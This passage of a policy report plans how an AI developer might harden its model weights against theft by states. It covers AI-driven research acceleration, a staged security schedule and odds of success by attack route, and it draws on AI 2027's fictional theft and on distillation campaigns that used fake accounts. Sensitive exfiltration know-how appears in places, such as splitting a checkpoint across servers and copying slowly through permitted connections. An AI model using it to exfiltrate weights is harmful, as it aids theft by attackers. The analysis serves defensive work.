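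*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

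Progress that used to take 24 months takes about 13 months at 1.9 times the old pace, and 17 months at 1.4 times. Nothing suggests that secure buildings or new chips now take half as long, so a security schedule from 2025 is probably late by now.

On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace, with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic based its statement on expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had said in a report dated the day before that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in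 mind or when it expected them, so other developers can't tell from the announcement how many months they have.

The date is uncertain even in hindsight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, the company's private figures implied a speedup of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also admitted that it once recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. A developer that waits for proof before hardening could lose months.

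Progress on individual tasks also suggests a near deadline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. For public models, that length has reached up to 27 hours, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

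In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

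Her estimate is very uncertain, but it shows why a state would want to steal such a model. The thief would get a tool that speeds up AI research.

A developer could reasonably plan for a deadline 12 months away while preparing for one in three months or four years, because this evidence doesn't support a single date.

### Rules for the order

The same engineers usually look after the storage, write the interfaces and fix the network, so they can't do everything at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that new research interfaces would cut the monthly chance of theft by 0.4 percentage points and take a team four months, while separating office accounts from the clusters would cut it by 0.2 points and take the same team one month. If the team builds the interfaces first, the delays add 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points of risk. If it separates the accounts first, they add 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 =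 2.2 points. Separating the accounts should go first because it removes more risk per month of work.

This arithmetic applies only to jobs that compete for the same people. A company spends most of the lead time for a new chip or building waiting for someone else, so a few employees can start the process on day one without delaying other work. RAND likewise suggests that a company moving up several security levels within a few years start the slow measures in parallel with the quick ones.

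The risk figures in a real plan would be guesses. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones reduce risk the most. Since a thief needs only one open route, a developer should put a basic defense on every route to the weights before perfecting any one defense.

Some measures have to wait for others, even if the arithmetic would put them earlier. A developer can't set a tight egress limit until it knows what traffic its teams need, and approval rules do little while stray copies of the weights remain.

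Reversibility matters because the deadline is uncertain. A developer can restore a researcher's access in an hour, so it can withdraw access on weak evidence. It can't undo the construction of a building, but it can pay for the design first and decide later whether to build. Deleting old copies of the weights is also irreversible, so the developer should first check that it has a working backup.

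The last consideration is how much each measure slows research. Moving a tool to a new interface takes engineers' time once, while an isolated room slows its users every day. A developer should limit measures that cause ongoing delays to its most dangerous models at first, and extend them to other models only if it has to.

### The plan

Suppose a developer adopts a plan on January 1, 2027. The developer is roughly at SL2, and 150 of its employees have standing access to the weights. It sells access to its models, owns one data center with NVIDIA Blackwell servers, and rents space in others.

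The sequence below is a synthesis for this invented company, not a published standard. RAND judged most of its urgent priorities feasible within about a year, which supports the overall pace of the first three stages. Lead times with no source in the table are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Working by | Measure | Lead time | What it mainly stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
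| Day 30 | Search for stray copies and delete them | 2 to 4 weeks for a first search | Theft of a forgotten copy | Copies in unfamiliar formats |
| Day 30 | Cut direct access to about 20 people, with permissions that expire | Days | Misuse of stolen logins | The people who remain, and administrators |
| Day 30 | Basic two-person approval | 2 to 4 weeks | An insider acting alone | Collusion, careless approvers, emergency bypasses |
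| Day 30 | Block outbound traffic by default, with a loose cap on the rest | 2 to 4 weeks | Fast copying over the network | Slow copying through permitted connections |
| Day 30 | Central logs, decoy files and an outside response firm | Days to weeks | Intruders who explore unnoticed | Insiders who know where the files are |
| Day 30 | Phone ban near the weights; identity checks in person | Days to weeks | Hidden recorders, false identities | Genuine employees whom a state recruits |
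| Month 6 | Separate office systems and the management network | 1 to 6 months; the Foundation for American Innovation calls the management network near-term | Intruders spreading from email or remote-repair tools | Flaws in the guarded machines between them |
| Month 6 | Central storage and reviewed interfaces | 3 to 6 months for common tasks | Copying by authorized users | Flaws in the interfaces; unusual research |
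| Month 6 | Hardware egress limit for internal models | 3 to 6 months at a site the developer owns | Copying by an intruder who controls the software | Drives that people carry out; copies that serve customers |
| Month 6 | Exit searches, locked racks and faster alarm response | 1 to 6 months | Theft of drives | Parts that someone altered before delivery |
| Month 6 | Insider threat program and private vetting of custodians | 2 to 6 months | Some planted or disgruntled staff | People whom a state has spent years preparing |
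| Month 6 | First red-team exercise | 1 to 2 months | Gaps that the defenders overlooked | Bribery, wiretaps and very patient attackers |
| Month 12 | Separate zone for the weights, with approved code only | 6 to 12 months | Intruders who control research systems | Harmful combinations of approved programs |
| Month 12 | Confidential mode for serving models | 3 to 9 months on existing servers | Administrators or intruders who control the host software | Physical attacks; flaws in the serving program |
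| Month 12 | Checks for data hidden in answers | About 6 months for a prototype, going by Anthropic's related project | Theft disguised as customer traffic | Small secrets, such as encryption keys |
| Later; start on day one | Clearances for staff on a classified contract | 6 to 12 months; ClearanceJobs gives averages of 197 and 243 days | Applicants with hidden foreign ties | Staff who are ineligible; recruitment after vetting |
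| Later; start on day one | Own team with experience of state attackers | 1 to 3 years | Quiet intruders with genuine logins | Methods that only governments know |
| Later; start on day one | Small shielded site for a finished model | 18 to 36 months, from Area Development's figures for SCIFs | Break-ins, wiretaps and leaked signals | The cluster that trained the model |
| Later; start on day one | Air gap for training and research | 2 to 5 years, from the SL5 Task Force's target and RAND's example | Most remote attacks | Infected drives, insiders, copies outside the gap |
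| Later; start on day one | Chips with their own memory isolation and tamper protection | 3 years or more | Attacks through the host processor; many physical attacks | Tampering during design or manufacture |

Anthropic's project in the table verifies that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company had begun it by April 2, 2026, and had a prototype running on real traffic by the end of September. Anthropic designed it to detect a tampered model, but similar checks can reveal hidden data. Another developer might go faster by using published methods, though calibrating the alarms would still take time.

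The items at the bottom of the table need only small first steps. On January 1, the developer can send chipmakers a list of required features, hire a designer for the small site, advertise for experienced investigators and ask government agencies about a classified contract. It should also order the network equipment for the hardware egress limit, since late delivery would push back the month-6 stage.

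Months two to six are the busiest. If 60 research tools read the weights directly and each takes an engineer one month to rewrite (both figures are invented), the interface work alone would occupy 15 engineers for four months. Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 engineers suggests a large company could staff this plan. A smaller developer could rewrite the most-used tools first and suspend the rest.

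AI agents may shorten the software jobs, including rewriting tools and sorting through old permissions. They won't do much to speed up construction, chip manufacturing or government investigations, which is another reason to start the slow items immediately.

### Proposals that start elsewhere

Published proposals put different parts of this plan first. Thiergart and colleagues start with the slow items and leave activation for later. This gets the orders in early, but the developer has to recognize the danger six months ahead, and Anthropic's experience shows that even a company watching for acceleration can notice it late.

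*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the riskier internal models, which a company could also use to try out strict security before extending it to everything else.

This works well for an unreleased model with new abilities. It does less for a version of a public model that differs only in lacking safeguards, because a thief could steal the public model's weights from a less secure server and remove the safeguards. A developer should therefore rank internal models by the abilities they add beyond those of the models it already sells.

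A small secure site for running models, which Rosen, Covino and Nevo all recommend, is the best first building to commit to. But by the plan's figures it would open between mid-2028 and January 2030, so it can't replace the first-year measures.

Another approach is to postpone the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*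 (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may wait longer if its progress is unsatisfactory by January, and that it has limited employees' use of a frontier model.

Six weeks is enough for the day-30 stage of the plan but not for the interfaces or the weight zone. A delay also protects only weights that don't exist yet. It is most useful when a particular measure is nearly ready, because the new model is then never stored on the less secure system.

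These approaches are mostly compatible, but they need the same engineers. With a deadline about a year away, Anthropic sensibly put broad hardening ahead of its study of isolated networks. Delaying a chip or building order by the same four and a half months would be harder to justify, because placing an order takes few people.

### If the deadline slips by three years

Suppose the developer planned for January 2028, but AI research stalls and the dangerous model arrives in January 2031. The small site would be ready by then. Better chips could arrive as early as January 2030, and the air gap would be ready between January 2029 and January 2032. These three slow orders would therefore be more useful than in the original schedule, in which none was due before the deadline.

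The main waste would come from restrictions that slow research for three extra years. If they cost 1,000 researchers 5 percent of their time, the company loses 150 researcher-years. If they apply only to the 50 people who work with the most dangerous models, it loses 7.5. (These figures are also invented.)

The developer should review the plan at months 6 and 12. If the deadline has moved later, it can keep the low-effort measures, such as separate accounts, expiring permissions and central logs, and relax some of the restrictions that slow research. It should rehearse restoring those restrictions at least once a year, since staff and software change.

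The developer should also delay buying equipment that soon goes out of date, such as AI chips. Walls, shielding and power connections last for decades, so it can build the site with spare power and cooling, then buy the chips a few months before the site opens.

### If a theft comes to light in month two

Suppose that on day 45 the new logs show an unexplained stream of 40 megabits per second leaving a server that holds the weights. It has run for nine days through a backup connection that the default block permits. In that time it has carried 3.9 terabytes, more than the 2.5 terabytes that a 10-terabyte model takes up when compressed to a quarter of its size. The developer has to assume that a thief has the whole model.

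The developer should immediately close the connection, suspend all direct access to the weights and preserve the logs. It should also stop moving weights into new storage, because an intruder who controls an administrator's account could follow them there. Its first priority is now to replace passwords and keys and rebuild the approval service and key server from trusted copies. RAND's SL3 already calls for frequent searches for intruders and comparisons with a known good configuration, so the developer would be doing this work earlier than planned.

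If the thief turns out to be an employee, rebuilding servers is less urgent. The developer should instead review every request that person made or approved, look for accomplices and bring forward the exit searches and the insider threat program.

If another model is still training on the same cluster, the developer should pause the run within hours and search the cluster before resuming, because the thief may target that model's checkpoints next. The pause may delay the model by weeks, but it is now the most valuable thing the developer has left to protect. According to Amodei, US companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. A stolen copy of a leading model could wipe out much of that lead.

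The developer should also warn the government and other AI companies, because the same method may work against them. Its own misuse team needs to know too, because a thief can search the stolen copy for jailbreaks without anyone watching and then try them on the version that customers use.

The developer should continue its slow orders for the secure site and better chips unchanged. The theft shows that someone is willing to attack this developer, and its next models will need those protections even more.

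## Whether quick measures stop the most capable state attackers

A year of quick measures would bring a typical leading developer to about SL3, with a few measures from SL4. These measures probably can't stop an OC5 operation, a top-priority effort by one of the most capable states, but they can make a theft slower, easier to notice and less likely to succeed.

One argument for relying on quick measures is that they close the easiest routes to the weights, so a state has to use scarce tools and risk exposure. Another is that delay helps the developer, because newer models soon supersede whatever the state steals.

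Quick measures may not stop the most capable state attackers, because a thief needs only one way in. These measures do little against recruited insiders, attacks through the supply chain or access that a state gained years ago. If a model can automate AI research, a single theft may be decisive. RAND's experts could not agree whether quick measures would stop such attackers, and no public test has settled the question.

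### Closing the cheapest routes

Suppose a state can try four independent routes to the weights, each with its own chance of success in a single campaign. The odds in the table are invented.

| | Network | Stolen credentials | Supply chain | Physical | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 68% |
| After quick measures | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 41% |
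| Network and credential routes closed completely | 0% | 0% | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| After quick measures, if the state shifts its effort | 10% | 15% | 30% | 20% | 57% |
| After quick and slow measures | 10% | 15% | 7.5% | 5% | 33% |

The theft fails only if all four routes fail. Before the plan, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 32 percent, so the state has a 68 percent chance of success. Quick measures that cut the network route to 10 percent and stolen credentials to 15 percent lower its chance of success to 41 percent. Even if both routes were closed completely, the state would still have a 23.5 percent chance of succeeding through the other two.

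The quick measures still help, even though an attacker needs only one open route. In this example, they lower the total risk from 68 to 41 percent, while halving the supply-chain and physical odds, which takes the slow measures, would lower it only to 63 percent. If the developer has already taken the quick measures, the same halving lowers the risk from 41 to 33 percent, so the slow measures remove more risk once the easy routes are closed.

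These odds are for one campaign, and a state can try again. Over three campaigns with the same odds, it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once after the quick measures, and a 55 percent chance even with the network and credential routes closed.

### Correlated routes and adaptive attackers

Real attack routes are not independent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an attack typically chains several techniques together. Suppose a remote theft takes three steps (getting into the network, reaching the weights and sending them out), and each succeeds 80 percent of the time. The whole theft then succeeds 51 percent of the time. A bandwidth limit that halves the chance of the last step succeeding cuts that to 26 percent, whether the thief got in through a software flaw or a stolen password. Quick measures that block a shared step can therefore do more than the table suggests.

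Routes may also succeed or fail together, for example because they all depend on the security team missing the same signs. In the extreme case, the weaker routes work only when the best one does, so the attacker's total chance of success would equal the best route's chance, which is 40 percent before the quick measures and 15 percent after them.

A weakness shared by all the measures can also raise the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the state already controls an administrator who can get around every measure. The total chance of theft after the quick measures then rises from 41 to 47 percent, and more work on the four routes cannot bring it below 10 percent while the administrator risk remains.

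An attacker that adapts is a bigger problem. Suppose the state moves its hacking budget to bribery and tampering, and doubles the chance that the supply-chain and physical routes succeed. The total chance of theft after the quick measures is then 57 percent instead of 41, which cancels more than half of the benefit of those measures.

How long quick measures help therefore depends heavily on how fast a state can switch to other routes of attack. It can redirect money quickly, but recruiting a technician or getting an altered part into the right server can take months or years. Quick measures probably give the most protection in their first year or two, before the state has developed those routes. A developer that spends this time only on more quick measures will have little left to add once the state can use them.

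### Recruited insiders, suppliers and old access

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, describes a theft that exploits gaps quick measures tend to leave. Chinese intelligence has spent years getting into OpenBrain, a fictional US developer. In February 2027, it uses an insider's administrator account to reach about 25 servers and extracts encryption keys from a confidential virtual machine. Each server sends out about 4 percent of a 3-terabyte checkpoint. The active phase takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the transfer, but the thieves still get the weights.

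Several quick measures would have interfered with this theft. A combined limit of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data would have stretched the transfer to 28 days, so the alert would have come in time. Two-person approval would have forced the spies to find a second insider or take over a second account. Confidential mode would have helped less, because the thieves break it in the scenario, and researchers have broken the Intel and AMD protections it relies on.

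Chinese intelligence could have responded by recruiting a second person, and quick vetting is weak against a state that prepares someone for years. In January 2025, about ten participants in an online workshop estimated the chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project tried to avoid this. Their combined estimate was 51 percent (Dean 2025, *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*).

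If every researcher carries the same independent risk, a 51 percent chance for 200 people implies about 0.36 percent each, and only 7 percent for a group of 20. Dean starts from a slightly higher rate of 0.5 percent, which he describes as roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. That gives about 10 percent for a group of 20.

Limiting access to the weights to 20 people takes days and can reduce the risk from malicious insiders, even if it can't identify them. But the estimate of 7 to 10 percent is optimistic against the most capable state attackers (OC5), who can concentrate on such a small group.

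Quick measures do less about suppliers, because inspections can miss a change inside a chip and replacing the chip's maker takes years.

It is harder to judge whether quick measures stop attackers who already have access. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned of a sustained campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks worldwide. The warning was not about AI companies, but it shows that some states break in long before they need the access. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places.

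Replacing passwords and keys and rebuilding servers forces out many such intruders, but not those who have altered the firmware. The first few months of clean-up therefore reduce the risk from old access, but the developer should not assume that it starts with a clean network.

### What a theft costs the attacker

Even the top cyber powers can run only a few OC5 operations. If a developer can defeat most OC4 operations, a state has to give up some other top-priority target to attack that developer. The state also risks losing an agent, a hidden device or an unknown software flaw that it could have used elsewhere.

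In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's intelligence agencies think they can steal the model weights of the fictional company OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Their leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that OpenBrain may protect too well.

AI is making previously unknown software flaws easier to find. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an April 2026 comparison of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario with actual events, cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. A state with a similar model could quickly replace a flaw it could no longer exploit.

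The developer can use the same kind of AI model as an attacker to search its own code for flaws first, and AI can't so easily replace a recruited engineer or a planted device. After a year of quick measures, people the developer trusts and physical access will therefore probably be the hardest things for a state to get. Both are hard to get quickly, which supports the premise, but less so if the state already has them.

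Fear of exposure deters a state only if someone is likely to discover the theft. The typical spy in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for about four months. Monitoring that could catch a quiet intruder within days would greatly increase the state's risk of exposure. It requires logs and decoys, which can be set up quickly, and experienced investigators, who take longer to find.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

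A stolen model loses its value as the thief's own models catch up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast update by members of the *AI 2027* team, puts Chinese models about four months behind American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. The team adds that the index arguably understates the gap, so the true figure may be closer to Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months. If copying the weights takes longer than the gap, the stolen model will be no better than the thief's own by the time the copy is complete.

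If the thief has to use the network, limits on outgoing data can delay a theft that long for internal models, but often not for popular public ones. The premise is therefore much stronger for internal models.

A stolen model that helps automate AI research could be valuable even if its developer already had a better one. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, stealing OpenBrain's first model built for AI research would speed up China's research by nearly 50 percent, so a year of research would take about eight months.

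The benefit of stealing a model depends on the models the thief already has. If those sped up research by 30 percent (an invented figure), the thief could do a year's research in about nine months without the theft, and the stolen model would save only about five more weeks. The thief also needs enough chips to run thousands of copies. *AI 2027* put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 12 percent, which its team still considered reasonable in 2026.

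Faster progress also makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace. At that rate, a model falls as far behind in four months as it used to in nearly eight.

A theft would be most dangerous when only one developer's models can automate research. Even an old copy could then help the thief build a better model, which would help build the next one. Nobody knows how long such a period would last or whether the gains would keep compounding. During that period, the developer can't rely on a delay of a few months to make a theft harmless, so it needs a high chance of preventing the theft altogether, which quick measures don't offer against the most capable state attackers (OC5).

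### AI 2027's security forecast

After the theft in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth internet connections out of its data centers, a quick fix that slows research relatively little. With those connections closed, a similar theft of the next model, which is about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. *AI 2027* doesn't treat this as enough against an OC5 operation, the category for the most capable state attackers. US intelligence agencies also inspect the data centers and expect to learn in advance if China prepares a more intensive attempt.

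Dean sets out the schedule behind the story. He counts a developer as meeting a security level for weights if it would have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. This is stricter than RAND's cautious wording for SL5. But Dean's definition doesn't cover a theft that takes three months, so bandwidth limits count for more in his forecast than in RAND's benchmarks.

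In the forecast, OpenBrain is at security level 2 at the end of 2025 and level 3 at the end of 2026. It reaches level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027, about 12 months after level 3. The fictional leading Chinese developer reaches level 5 a few months earlier because it has moved its work to one closely guarded zone.

Dean's 12-month figure assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems with superhuman cybersecurity skills. At the January 2025 workshop, participants gave only a 32.8 percent chance that the US government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills. Dean therefore doubled the six months to 12, rather than adding up construction and chip delivery times.

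At that speed, a developer at SL3 today would reach SL5 in December 2027, before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028–2029. Secure buildings and new chips are unlikely to be ready by then, so Dean's 12-month figure looks optimistic unless AI greatly speeds up physical work or a government already has suitable sites.

### The workshop polls

Dean also used a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security in Berkeley, California. Of 30 participants, 27 answered.

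| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier model weights before 2030 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights voluntarily, without legal pressure or strong incentives and US government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| If the government made AI security its top defense priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for an entire frontier development effort would take less than six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

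The last answer is the most relevant to short-notice plans. Only six people thought SL5 was achievable in six months with almost unlimited money and political support, while 15 disagreed. The statement covers an entire development effort, including training and research, so someone could disagree with it and still think six months is enough to protect a finished model at a small site.

The samples are too small for precise conclusions. Even if the 27 people had been a random sample of security experts, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 41 percent, rather than 22 percent. The sample was also not random, because these people had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, and those who worry about theft are more likely to attend one.

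The January 2025 poll is weaker still, with about ten participants, although Dean reports its results to a tenth of a percentage point. Participants gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would discover within a month that a state had stolen weights in 2027. They gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates to fit the faster AI progress and greater government involvement in the scenario. The polls aren't independent evidence for his forecast, because he built it partly from them.

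They do give some evidence that people who study the problem doubt a last-minute effort can achieve SL5. The lead times for buildings, chips and vetted staff are better evidence that it can't.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about the speed of AI progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI is advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the leading company would first have AI that it prefers to all its human programmers in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

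The scenario's predictions about China were less accurate. In it, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 and builds a secure zone for it. The team says it would probably have heard if this had happened.

Security is also slightly behind the forecast. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches SL3 in 2026, but the team doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve that rating, because neither is secure against current AI agents. The team adds that model weights alone may be better protected. This roughly agrees with the disputed press reports about RAND's reviews.

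The fictional company OpenBrain closes its fast outbound connections only after a model is stolen. Anthropic's clusters already blocked outbound traffic by default in 2026, with no publicly known theft of its weights. That doesn't show Anthropic could have stopped the theft in the story, because blocking by default still leaves permitted connections open.

The forecast's main security event, the theft, is not due until February 2027. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, and that prediction will be checked in 2027. If nobody reports such a theft by then, the forecast may still have been right, because a successful state operation could stay secret.

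### Stealing the methods instead

A state that can't get the weights may instead steal algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how for building a model. A July 2026 study of this threat by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 attack vectors, six more than RAND's earlier list for weights. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation and getting information from former employees. The experts consulted for the study considered human intelligence (spying through people) the most important threat.

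Bandwidth limits are almost useless against the theft of valuable methods, which take up far less space than weights. Dean compares stealing 1 kilobyte of methods a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. He calls this roughly a million-fold difference, but his figures work out to two billion. A 10-megabit-per-second link can send a kilobyte in less than a thousandth of a second, and an engineer could also memorize it. Dean suggests that paying an office cleaner $5,000 might be enough to get important insights from a leading company.

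Stolen insights are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to build a model with them. But the insights can improve every later model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained eight months of a leading developer's progress could train an equally good model with half the computing power. That would be especially valuable to a country short of advanced chips.

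The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. Companies can start informally by sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. Formal compartments, labels on documents and checks on copying take more work, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably achieve them.

Stopping the most capable states would take much more. At the highest security level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers would face travel restrictions, could not work remotely and might be housed on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to disrupt research more than the equivalent protections for weights, because researchers discuss the secrets in everyday conversation.

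If a state can get algorithmic insights without the weights, the case for spending heavily on weights alone is weaker, but protecting them is still useful. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals algorithmic secrets for years before it takes the weights, and the weights still give it a large boost. A state would probably take both if it could. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting the weights helps protect those methods.

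### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires even less access, because the attacker can pose as a customer. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites an outside estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model on examples. If the three companies split the exchanges equally, each would have 8 to 21 times that many tokens. The companies were also hard to block. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

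NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI and says the Chinese government is likely aware of the practice. It also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

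It is uncertain how much the companies gained from the copied answers. Measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, once with the answers and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the data to do this and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the benefit probably depends on the ability the attacker wants to copy and the design of the model.

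Distillation is also a poor substitute for stealing an internal model, because it requires sending the model questions, and outsiders can do that only with the models a company sells. If the first model able to automate AI research stays inside the company, a state that wants it will still need the weights, the methods or unauthorized access to the running model.

Many defenses against distillation are quick to implement. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, comparing suspicious activity across companies, and subtly changing the answers suspected copiers receive to make those answers less useful for training. A developer needs good evidence before it alters answers, because it could misidentify honest customers and give them worse answers.

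Public exposure has not stopped distillation. AI companies disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026, and the agencies' advisory in September still described them as ongoing. A company running such a campaign can replace a lost fake account within minutes, while an intelligence agency may need years to replace a spy. Distillation is therefore likely to continue even where fear of exposure would discourage a state from stealing the weights.
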